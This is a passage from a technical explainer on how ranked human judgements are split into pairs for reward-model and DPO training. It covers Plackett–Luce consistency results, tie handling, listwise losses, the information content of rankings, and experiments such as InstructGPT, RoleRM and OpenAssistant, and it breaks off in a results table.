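In Community Alignment, many annotators judged the same prepared openings, and 2,582 prompts have judgements from at least ten people each. After the first turn, each annotator wrote the next message and could continue immediately. People who start from the same prompt soon write different follow-ups, so annotators overlap mostly on first turns.

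## Splitting a ranking into pairs

The pairwise loss takes two replies at a time, but judges often rank more than two. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, ranked at least four replies to each prompt. Developers must choose which pairs to extract from each ranking, a step that statisticians call rank breaking. The choice affects the amount of training data and can also affect what the reward model learns. Some ways of breaking a ranking lead the model to learn the wrong score differences, and collecting more rankings does not correct them.

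### The Plackett–Luce model

To tell whether a set of pairs is distorted, one needs an assumption about how judges produce rankings. The usual one is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to any number of replies. The judge picks the best reply first, then the best of those left, and so on. A reply with score $r$ has weight $w = e^r$, and its chance at each step is its share of the total weight still available:

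$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_{i+1} + \cdots + w_K}$$

Suppose replies A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1. The judge puts A first with probability 3/6. B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 1/3. If 60 judges ranked these replies, the expected numbers would be:

| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
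|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A is above B in 36 of the 60 rankings and below it in 24, so the odds of A ranking above B are 1.5, the same as the ratio of their weights. The odds equal the ratio of the weights for any two replies, whatever else is in the list, so *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) treats Bradley–Terry as a special case of Plackett–Luce. One set of scores can therefore describe both pairs and rankings.

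Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe the model in a second way, by adding random noise to each score and sorting the results. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed to one side, the rankings have exactly the probabilities above. This description is useful for datasets in which a judge scores each reply separately and the replies are then ranked by score.

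### Five ways to break a ranking

The table shows which pairs each method takes from a ranking of four replies (A, B, C, D) and how many pairs it takes from a ranking of any length.

| Method | Pairs from A, B, C, D | Pairs from K replies | Pairs from 9 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD | K(K−1)/2 | 36 |
| Neighbours only | AB, BC, CD | K−1 | 8 |
| Best against each of the rest | AB, AC, AD | K−1 | 8 |
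| Best against worst | AD | 1 | 1 |
| Best against one other at random | AB, AC or AD | 1 | 1 |

Applied to the 60 rankings of three replies, the five methods disagree about how much better A is than B:

| Method | A beats B | B beats A | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Neighbours only | 26 | 19 | 1.37 |
| Best against each of the rest | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Best against worst | 10 | 5 | 2 |
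| Best against one other at random | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |

The true odds are 1.5, so using neighbours understates A's advantage and using the extremes overstates it. C comes between A and B in 15 of the 60 rankings, and A beats B by 2 to 1 in those 15. The ratio is higher there because B is more likely than A to finish below C. C beats B one time in three when A is first, but beats A only one time in four when B is first. The neighbours-only method drops these 15 rankings and keeps the other 45, while the best-against-worst method keeps only these 15. Both methods therefore select comparisons of A and B by where the judge put C, which is related to which of the two won.

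Comparing the best reply with each of the rest avoids this problem. A comes first 30 times and B 20 times, and this ratio would still be 3 to 2 if C were much stronger or weaker. Comparing the best reply with just one of the others, picked at random, halves both counts but doesn't change the ratio. The pick has to be random because if the developer always chooses the runner-up, A beats B 20 times and loses 15 times, and the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.33.

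Using all pairs also works, since the judge settles each pair when choosing the higher-ranked of the two replies. Both replies are still available at that step, so the odds between them equal the ratio of their weights.

A reward model has to fit all the pairs at once. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the expected counts, with the weight of C set to 1, gives these results:

| Training pairs | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
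|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Neighbours only | 2.34 | 1.74 | 1 |
| Best against worst | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The order is right in every row, so a test that only checks whether the better reply gets the higher score would not reveal the distortion. The training loss would not reveal it either, at least for best against worst, because weights of 5, 2.5 and 1 exactly reproduce all three pair odds in that case.

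The size of the score differences still matters for training the language model. With the DPO formula and $\beta = 0.5$, the true weights would multiply the reference model's ratio of A's probability to C's by 9, while the weights from best-against-worst pairs would multiply it by 25. A larger $\beta$ would not fully correct this, because the score difference between A and C grows by 46%, from 1.10 to 1.61, while the difference between A and B grows by 71%.

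### When the pairs lead to the right scores

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow without limit. In 2013 Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that, for rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, their estimates are consistent when made from all pairs, or from only the pairs that match the top item with each of the others. Estimates from pairs of neighbours in the ranking are consistent only in the trivial case where all the weights are equal.

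A year later, *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) established the general rule that a developer who compares the reply in a given position with any lower reply must compare it with all the lower ones. Comparing only neighbours breaks this rule because it includes best against second but not best against third. Under the same rule, the bottom two positions are the only pair that works on its own. In the example, A and B take the last two places ten times, and A wins six of those, which again gives odds of 1.5.

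Reward models are fitted by maximising the likelihood of pairs, but both of these papers used a different method. In *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, Zhao and Xia (2018) proved a corresponding rule for likelihood. They also let the weight of the comparisons differ between positions. Pairing the best reply with one other reply chosen at random satisfies their rule, because on average it gives equal weight to every comparison with the best reply and no weight to the rest.

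These results depend on the skewed noise in the Plackett–Luce model. If the noise is normally distributed instead, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia showed that using all pairs is the only consistent method. If the skew goes the other way, as if the judge picked the worst reply first and worked upwards, each chosen reply has to be compared with all those *above* it. Comparing only the best reply with the worst fails in all of these cases. Using all pairs is the safest choice when nobody knows how the judges work, because it counts each pair in every ranking.

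In simulations with up to 1,000 rankings, the 2013 team found larger errors when they used only neighbouring pairs than when they used all pairs. They repeated the test on 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, using the full Plackett–Luce fit as the reference. The estimates from neighbouring pairs did not converge to that fit.

These theorems concern a fixed set of items, such as the ten kinds of sushi, that appear in many rankings, whereas a given reply usually appears in only one ranking in a reward model's training data, and the model has to generalise from its text. Even so, the loss pulls scores towards the odds that hold across similar cases, so a biased selection of pairs should bias a reward model in the same direction. The theorems don't quantify this effect, which depends on the replies and the judges.

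### How InstructGPT used its rankings

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between 4 and 9 replies. They used every pair in each ranking, which produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. With 33,000 prompts, that comes to between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, as if they were unrelated. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples and did worse on new ones. They attribute this to how often the model trains on each reply. A reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs uses it in up to eight separate updates. Their reward models tended to overfit after one pass even without such repetition.

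Their remedy was to put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch element, a unit that the software processes together in one update. The loss for a prompt $x$ with $K$ ranked replies is the average over its pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the reply in position $i$, and $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. Each reply now contributes to one update per pass, which combines the effects of all its comparisons. Suppose the model scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the judge agrees with that order. Before averaging, the comparison with A pushes B's score down by 0.27 and the comparison with C pushes it up by 0.27. These cancel in a joint update. In a shuffled dataset, the model would move B's score one way and later move it back, and could memorise something about B's text each time.

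Grouping also saves computation. The reward model scores each reply once and reuses that score in every comparison. Nine replies therefore need 9 forward passes (runs of the model over one prompt and reply), while processing the 36 pairs separately would take 72. For four replies, the numbers are 4 and 12. Ouyang and colleagues report that validation accuracy and loss also improved greatly once the model no longer overfitted.

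Comparisons from the same ranking are correlated because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Three independent comparisons could instead form a loop, and with Bradley–Terry weights of 3, 2 and 1 they would do so 20% of the time. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) points out that developers can treat pairs from a full ranking as Bradley–Terry data, but that this ignores the dependence between them. The dependence does not bias the scores when the developer uses all pairs, but it makes 36 comparisons from one ranking less informative than 36 separate judgements.

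### How much each prompt should count

Grouping the pairs and dividing by their number are separate steps. Without the division, as Lambert notes, prompts with more replies would dominate the loss. A prompt with nine replies would contribute 36 terms, and one with four would contribute only 6. Turns with more replies can dominate in the same way in conversation data.

Dividing by the number of pairs makes every prompt count equally. This is arguably too strict, because ordering nine replies takes more judgements than ordering four. As a compromise, Khetan and Oh suggest dividing each comparison's weight by the number of replies ranked below the better one, so that each of the judge's successive choices has a total weight of 1. In a ranking of four, the three comparisons with the best reply each get 1/3, the two between the second reply and those below it each get 1/2, and the last gets 1.

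| Weighting | Total for 4 replies | Total for 9 replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair counts 1 | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| Every choice counts 1 (Khetan and Oh) | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Every prompt counts 1 (Ouyang and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, all three weightings estimate the same true scores, although in simulations Khetan and Oh's weighting was more accurate than equal weights for the same data. When a reward model cannot fit all kinds of prompts, the choice of weighting also affects which kinds it fits best.

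### Neighbours, extremes and all pairs in RoleRM

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of splitting rankings into pairs, using the same data. RoleRM is a reward model for role play, in which a language model replies as a given character. Trained annotators ranked five replies at a time, and the team collected about 35,000 conversations. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on each set of pairs with the same settings.

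The "best/worst" set in this study is larger than the single best-against-worst pair defined above. It contains every pair that includes the best or the worst reply, which makes seven pairs for five replies.

| Pairs used | Pairs per ranking of 5 | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 4 | About 140,000 | Did not converge reliably |
| Best/worst | 7 | About 220,000 | Improved early, then fluctuated |
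| All pairs | 10 | About 290,000 | Improved for two passes, then declined slightly |

The failure with neighbouring pairs fits the theory's advice, but the theory probably does not explain it. In the three-reply example, using neighbouring pairs makes the score differences too small but keeps the order right, which should not stop a model from converging. Ding and colleagues blame weak and inconsistent training signals, since neighbouring replies are close in quality. Annotators are also most likely to misorder these pairs. The set of neighbouring pairs was less than half the size of the set of all pairs, so the model made fewer updates in each pass, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of pairs from the effect of their type.

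The best/worst set breaks the rule for Plackett–Luce rankings, because it compares the second reply with the fifth but not with the third or fourth. It still did much better than the neighbours set. Here, too, the model may describe the annotators poorly. Plackett–Luce assumes that they rank from the top down, but their instructions were to find the best and worst replies first and then order the rest.

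Using majority votes and a second check to remove uncertain samples made training more stable and improved validation performance for both of the larger sets. Experts then reviewed some of the uncertain groups again, but confirmed only the best and worst reply in each, because ordering all five was difficult even for experienced annotators. Adding these cases to the cleaned set of all pairs improved the results further.

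The final RoleRM chose the better reply 88.3% of the time on the team's benchmark, compared with 70.6% for the best existing open model. This is weak evidence about the effect of rank breaking, because Ding and colleagues trained the final version on a mix of about 205,000 human-labelled pairs, other role-play data and general preference datasets.

### Ties and partial rankings

Neither Bradley–Terry nor Plackett–Luce gives ties any probability, but judges often find two replies equally good. Suppose that, of 100 judges, 40 prefer reply A, 20 prefer reply B and 40 call it a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 2 to 1, and the best-fitting score difference is 0.69. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 60 to 40 and a difference of 0.41. Making judges guess instead of calling a tie would give about the same result on average, with more noise. Dropping ties therefore exaggerates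 differences between replies if a tie means that the judge saw no difference, but does less harm if it means that the judge did not read the replies properly.

Ties in longer rankings can also bias the remaining pairs. Under Plackett–Luce, this happens with ties at the top but not at the bottom. If judges name only the best of A, B and C, leaving the other two tied, their choices give the correct odds of 1.5 for A over B, as shown above. If they name only the worst, B is last in 16 of the 60 rankings and A in 9, so the resulting pairs put the odds of A over B at 1.78.

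Khetan and Oh give a general rule for such partial rankings. A reply is a *separator* if the ranking shows whether each other reply is above or below it. Comparisons between a separator and the replies below it are safe if they are weighted equally. Take a ranking with A first, then B, C and D tied, then E, then F. It implies 12 comparisons, but only 6 are safe: A against each of the other five, and E against F. Using B over E would cause bias, because the ranking does not show how B compares with C and D.

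In simulated rankings of 128 items with separators in eight random positions, the error from safe pairs kept shrinking as the data grew, while the error from the same number of randomly chosen pairs did not. With little data, though, the biased method could be more accurate because its estimates varied less from sample to sample. A developer with few rankings may therefore reasonably accept some bias to get more pairs.

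This analysis assumes that the positions of the ties are fixed in advance, as on a form where judges name only the top two replies. When a judge declares a tie because two replies seem close, the tie depends on the quality of those replies. Khetan and Oh leave that case to future research.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian et al., 2026) treats near-ties as noise in the ranking. Its training loss mixes the observed ranking with the one the model currently rates least likely, which is always the reverse of the model's own order. If the least likely ranking has a 10% share, the penalty grows as the model becomes very confident about any order, including the correct one. This limits the harm from near-ties in which the judge's order was close to a coin flip, but the same penalty applies to rankings with clear differences.

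### Reducing a scored list to one pair

In some datasets, such as the widely used UltraFeedback, a judge, often a language model, gives each reply a score. Lambert describes the most common practice as reducing the scores to a chosen and a rejected reply. This suits DPO, whose standard form takes one pair at a time. A developer could instead turn the scores into a ranking and use all pairs.

Suppose four replies to a prompt have scores of 9, 8, 8 and 4. The highest-scoring reply is the natural one to choose, but there are several ways to pick the rejected one:

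| Rejected reply | Pair | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The worst | 9 and 4 | A clear contrast, but overstated differences |
| One of the others at random | 9 and 8 (two times in three) or 9 and 4 | Correct odds under Plackett–Luce, but more pairs that are hard to tell apart |
| A runner-up | 9 and 8 | Often a near-tie, and understated differences |

The choice of rejected reply involves a trade-off between bias and noise. If the judge is unreliable, a gap of five points is more likely to reflect a real difference than a gap of one. Always using the worst reply then gives cleaner labels, but the model never learns to choose between two good replies. Picking the rejected reply at random covers the whole range of quality but produces more mistaken labels.

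Whichever rule the developer uses, the training file contains only one pair. Four replies could provide six, or five here because two of the scores are equal. The file also omits the size of the gap between scores, so a pair with scores of 9 and 4 looks the same as one with scores of 9 and 8.

Meta tried to keep this information when it trained the reward models for Llama 2. As Lambert explains, the company subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference inside the loss:

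$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

If the judge gave the replies 5 and 2 points, $m$ could be 3. A reward model that scores the preferred reply one point higher then has a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.31 without the margin. Training keeps widening the gap between the scores until it is well above 3. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as it scaled up training.

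### Training on the whole ranking

Rank breaking is optional, because a developer can also train directly on the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking. Lambert gives the Starling chat models as an early example of a reward model trained this way. The same idea works for DPO. Wu and colleagues write the score of the reply in position $i$ as

$$g_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

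which leaves out the prompt-only term of the DPO score, because that term cancels at each step just as it does for a pair. The listwise DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{g_i}}{e^{g_i} + e^{g_{i+1}} + \cdots + e^{g_K}}$$

With two replies, the sum has one term and equals the ordinary DPO loss. With three, it has one term for choosing the best of the three and another for choosing the better of the remaining two. Suppose the judge ranks three replies A, B, C, and the model's current scores correspond to weights of 3, 2 and 1 for them. The first term is 0.69 and the second is 0.41, for a total of 1.10.

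The first term pushes A up by 0.50, B down by 0.33 and C down by 0.17. The second pushes B up by 0.33 and C down by 0.33. Overall, A goes up by 0.50, C goes down by 0.50, and B does not change. The loss thus treats B as worse than A and better than C within a single update. It also gives no probability to loops, which separate pairs would allow.

The listwise loss needs a complete order of the replies, so ties and partial rankings require extra work. The exact probability of a partial ranking is the sum of the probabilities of all the full rankings that agree with it. This is easy to compute for a few replies, but the number of rankings grows quickly, from 6 for three tied replies to 40,320 for eight.

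## How much a ranking tells compared with separate pairs

InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings became between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ranking nine replies produces 36 pairs, but those pairs carry less information than 36 separate judgements can. The difference already appears with four replies. They have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of four carries at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Six separate comparisons can carry up to 6 bits, because six answers can combine in 64 ways. Only 24 of those combinations form an order, and the other 40 contain a loop.

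| Replies | Possible orders | Most bits in a ranking | Pairs | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 6 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 36 | 0.51 |

These figures hold only when every order is equally likely. In the houseplant example, almost any judge would put the dark cupboard last. Someone who already expects that learns only whether the judge preferred A or B, which is about 1 bit instead of 2.6.

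### Why pairs from one ranking overlap

The pairs in a ranking carry overlapping information, partly because two pairs can determine a third. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Pairs also overlap when neither implies the other. In the noise description of the Plackett–Luce model, each reply gets one random draw per ranking, and that draw affects every pair that includes the reply. If A beats B, A probably had a favorable draw, which also helps it against C. For three equally good replies, the chance that A beats C is 1/2 before any other results are known, and 2/3 once A has beaten B.

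Pairs with no reply in common share no draws, so they are independent under this model. A ranking of four replies can be split into only two such pairs, such as A with B and C with D. A ranking of nine can be split into four, with one reply left over.

The remaining pairs still have some value, and Fisher information gives a way to measure it. This quantity describes how precisely data determine the scores: doubling it halves the variance of the best possible estimate in a large sample. Suppose all $K$ replies are equally good and judges follow the Plackett–Luce model. Picking the best of $m$ replies then gives $2(1-1/m)$ times as much information as one comparison. A full ranking is a series of such picks, from $K$ replies down to 2, so its worth in independent comparisons, spread evenly over the possible pairs, is

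$$N_K = 2\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

This value applies when a developer trains on the probability of the whole ranking. If the developer instead splits the ranking into all its pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model, the estimate is slightly less precise and the formula becomes $3K(K-1)/(2(K+1))$.

| Replies | Pairs | Worth as a whole ranking | Worth after splitting into all pairs | Worth if the judge names only the best |
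|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.78 |

A ranking of nine replies therefore gives about as much information as a third as many independent comparisons as it has pairs. That information grows roughly in proportion to the number of replies, while the number of pairs grows with the square. A tenth reply would add nine pairs, but only about as much information as 1.8 independent comparisons.

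By this measure, InstructGPT's rankings, once split into pairs, were equivalent to about 119,000 to 356,000 separate comparisons. A statistician who treated the 36 pairs from each ranking of nine replies as separate judgements would be overconfident, because the true margin of error would be 1.8 times the calculated one. All these figures are for replies of equal quality, and they change when some results are easy to predict.

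### Keeping the ranking whole or splitting it

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the same choice for a simple reward model. They assume that the true reward is linear:

$$r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of the prompt and reply, such as the output of a pretrained language model without its last layer. Only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. Judges rank the $K$ replies to each prompt according to the Plackett–Luce model with these rewards.

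Zhu and colleagues proved that training on all pairs and training on the whole ranking both find the right weights as the number of rankings $n$ grows. The guaranteed error of each method shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many rankings. InstructGPT's method of using all pairs is therefore sound under these assumptions. In large samples, however, training on the whole ranking gives estimates with lower variance. This follows from a general result in statistics, because the probability of the whole ranking is the true likelihood, unlike the product of the pair probabilities.

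The advantage is modest in the equal-quality case above. Splitting a ranking of four loses about 6% of the information, and splitting a ranking of nine loses 12.5%. A developer who splits would need about 7% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same precision.

For limited data, splitting has the better proven error bound, but the whole-ranking method had the smaller error in a simulation by Zhu and colleagues. The bound for the whole-ranking method contains a factor of $K^2$, which makes it about five times as large for nine replies as for four. The bound for split pairs has no such factor. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to a loose analysis of the whole-ranking method, and their simulation supports this explanation. They drew the features and the true weights at random in three dimensions and generated between 10 and 500 rankings, first of four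 replies and then of nine. Both methods converged as the number of rankings grew, and the whole-ranking method's lead was larger for nine replies than for four.

More precise scores don't guarantee a better language model. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible replies in which a model that always picks the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons it learns from. This happens because replies that are rare in the data can get scores that are too high by chance. Lowering the scores of poorly covered replies makes the loss shrink towards zero as the data grow. The penalty that keeps InstructGPT close to its starting point has a similar purpose. Longer rankings alone don't solve the problem, since they may still leave out the replies whose scores are unreliable.

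### What longer rankings add

Naming the best of nine replies produces eight pairs, but in the table above it is worth less than two independent comparisons. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, proved a more general version of this result. In their setting, a learner has $n$ items and wants to find one that is nearly the best. In each round it selects $k$ of them and sees either the winner or the top $m$ in order. An item counts as nearly the best if its chance of beating the true best is above $1/2 - \epsilon$, and the learner may fail with probability $\delta$. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the necessary number of rounds is:

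| Feedback in each round | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Winner of two items | $\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ |
| Winner of $k$ items | $\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ |
| Top $m$ of $k$ items, in order | $\frac{n}{m\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ |

The set size $k$ does not appear in any of these formulas. A larger set tests more items per round, but each item wins less often, and the two effects cancel. Seeing the top three in order cuts the number of rounds to about a third. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) shows the same pattern for the harder task of putting all $n$ items in order.

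The constant factors allow for the small gain in the table, where naming the best of nine replies is worth 1.78 comparisons. The table is also consistent with the effect of $m$, since the top three of nine replies are worth 5.2 comparisons, just under three times as much as the winner alone. Someone who collects preference data therefore gets little more information from one click on a screen with nine replies than from one click on a screen with two, because the gain comes from ordering the replies.

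A small experiment in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), using simulated driving and a lunar lander, supports the same conclusion. It compared learning from rankings with learning from preferences over 25 queries, each with three or five options. Rankings led to faster learning with both numbers of options, and rankings of three options did as well as preferences among five.

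Like the theorems on rank breaking, these results concern a fixed set of items. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, studied learning from the features of replies instead, and point out that earlier guarantees for rankings failed to improve with length, or even got worse. Their algorithm chooses the replies for each round itself, looking for the set with the highest average uncertainty. If every set has $K$ replies, then after $T$ rounds the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most of the order of

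$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Going from two replies to eight therefore halves the guaranteed shortfall, or reaches the same guarantee in a quarter of the rounds. Lee and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. The gap between the two results matters for the value of a ranking. The first guarantees a saving in rounds proportional to $K$, while the second would still permit one proportional to $K^2$, which is how the number of pairs grows. The Fisher information suggests that the true saving is closer to $K$, since each further reply adds less than two comparisons' worth.

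### Splitting often does as well in practice

The available tests do not favour training on whole rankings, although the theory does. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) report in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* that Lee and colleagues found that splitting the same rankings into pairs ran faster and gave better results than the full Plackett–Luce method. The theoretical advantage of whole rankings is small when the rankings are short, and it depends on the model being right, so the easier optimisation problem of training on pairs could outweigh it.

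Katkuri and colleagues made their own comparison on three simulated robot tasks: opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, judged which images showed the most progress towards the goal. Each round of training included four queries, with two to five images per query. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the three tasks and five runs of each:

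| Images per query | Pairs per query | Trained on whole rankings | Trained on split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 3 | 45% | 54% |
| 4 | 6 | 58% | 60% |
| 5 | 10 | 54% | 48% |

With two images the methods are identical, so the first row is a single result. Splitting had the higher average in six of the nine matched comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Success rates varied too widely between runs for the experiment to detect an advantage of a few per cent. For example, they ranged from 0% to 95% for the button task with whole rankings of four.

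The number of pairs made no clear difference either. Queries with five images produced ten times as many pairs as queries with two, but success was no higher, even though an oracle baseline averaged 91%, which left plenty of room to improve. If each pair were worth a separate judgement, the extra pairs would probably have helped, although the judge may also have made more mistakes when ordering five similar images.

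The choice of images to rank seemed to matter much more. In a small follow-up on the drawer task, with one ranking of three images per round, Katkuri and colleagues replaced random images with images from different stages of the task, and average success over three runs rose from 27% to 93%. This fits the approach of Lee and colleagues, who also deliberately select what to rank.

### The premises and their weak points

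Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and that only the last layer learns. Developers usually train the whole reward model, as they acknowledge for InstructGPT. A model that can change its features can also overfit, as InstructGPT's reward model did on shuffled pairs, and the variance formulas do not cover this overfitting. Grouping the pairs by prompt may therefore matter more than choosing between grouped pairs and whole rankings.

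The lower variance is also a large-sample result. The simulation had up to 500 rankings for three features, or 167 per feature. If a language model's last layer has 4,000 features, InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings come to about 8 per feature. Strong preferences make the guarantees for limited data weaker still. The bound for whole rankings multiplies the error by $e^{4s}$, where $s$ is the largest score the model allows. That factor is 55 for scores between −1 and 1, and almost 3,000 for scores between −2 and 2. Lee and colleagues avoided this exponential growth, which they describe as a basic limitation of most earlier work.

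A third assumption is that judges follow the Plackett–Luce model. If they don't, the formula for the whole ranking is not the true likelihood, and the proof that it is more precise no longer applies. RoleRM's annotators, for example, had instructions that did not fit the model. Zhu and colleagues leave other models of judgement, including one with normally distributed noise, to future work.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, question whether the noise in a ranking is independent, which casts doubt on any gain from longer rankings. Their learning method needs many comparisons between the same two options. Under the Plackett–Luce model, one ranking can provide several of these if it includes copies of both options. Pairs with no item in common are independent under this model, so a ranking of $K$ items gives $K/2$ independent comparisons and reduces the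 number of queries by a factor proportional to $K$. They prove this reduction but suggest that it may be an artefact of the model, because a person would probably not judge each copy independently.

Suppose a judge ranks four copies of reply A and four of reply B, and A beats B 60% of the time in separate comparisons. If the developer pairs each copy of A with a different copy of B, under the model all four results agree only 16% of the time. But anyone who noticed that the texts were identical would give the same answer four times, so the ranking would be worth one comparison rather than four.

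Nobody puts copies into a preference dataset, but ordinary replies can cause a milder version of the same problem. If 60% of judges consistently prefer short replies and 40% consistently prefer long ones, one judge's ranking of nine replies contains many choices that favour the same length, but it is only one vote on which length most people prefer. The Fisher information in the table is calculated as if the judge's draws for different replies were independent, so it overstates what the ranking reveals about people in general. Separate comparisons by one judge have the same flaw, but a developer can distribute them among several judges.

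Every model here also gives each reply a single score, which rules out circular preferences within one person. Wang, Liu and Jin cite experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, published in 1969, in which people did have such preferences. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must break the loop to produce a ranking, so the dataset does not record it, whereas three separate comparisons would. In this case the pairs contain more information than the ranking, although a reward model with one score per reply could not use it.

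### When preferences are almost certain

Scores become hard to pin down when one reply nearly always wins. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how this can affect comparisons that are missing from the data. Suppose a dataset compares A with C and C with B, but never A with B. A beats C 99% of the time, and C beats B only 2% of the time. Two reward models learn these preferences with a small error in the first number:

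| | A beats C | C beats B | Implied chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 99.99% | 2% | 99.5% |
| Model 2 | 98.01% | 2% | 50% |

The last column follows from the Bradley–Terry formula (Xu and Kankanhalli print about 96% for the first model, but their formula gives 99.5%). The two models give almost the same probabilities on the training data, but the first gives a 99.5% probability that A is better than B and the second gives 50%. This happens because score differences add up, and near certainty a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in score difference. Raising the probability that A is better than C from 98.01% to 99.99% raises the score difference between them from 3.9 to 9.2.

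To test this on a language model, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third and left out comparisons of the first and third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0% to near 100%. Not all of these jumps occurred where the theory predicted, which the researchers suggest may reflect existing biases in the model or difficulties in training.

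They also prove that rankings of three or more items are less sensitive than pairs. They measure sensitivity as the share of possible probabilities at which a small change in one preference causes a change more than $M$ times as large in another. For $M = 2$, their formulas give 7.4% for pairs and less than 4.2% for rankings. They conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust, though they cost more to collect.

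The proof does not fully support that conclusion. The formula tracks the probability that one reply beats another when the data are pairs, but the probability of one complete order, which is usually much smaller, when the data are rankings. The chance that A beats B depends on their scores in the same way under both models, so a reward model that learned the scores in the table from rankings would be just as fragile when it compared two replies. The experiment used only pairs, so it does not settle the matter.

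Rankings can still help because a ranking of A, B and C always includes the comparison between A and B, so the reward model does not have to infer it from two near-certain results. A flat dataset can provide the same comparison if the developer collects that third pair.

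## What training on trees and full rankings has shown

In theory, splitting a ranking of four replies into all its pairs loses only about 6% of the information, while keeping a single pair loses about three-quarters. Experiments show how much these losses affect trained language models. In the earliest experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on OpenAssistant's trees. Later, they compared two copies of a model, one trained on rankings and the other on pairs from the same set of ranked replies.

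### OpenAssistant's own models

In 2023 Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned open models from the Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon families. The supervised versions imitated replies from the dataset. For LLaMA 30B, the team also trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning. Outside evaluators then ran four tests: an average of seven language-understanding tasks; HumanEval, which tests programming; OpenAI Evals, a broad set of tasks; and the Vicuna rating, an Elo score based on wins and losses against other chatbots.

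| Model | Understanding | Vicuna rating | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, base | 60.33 | – | – | – |
| Pythia 12B, supervised | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA 65B, base | 67.24 | – | – | – |
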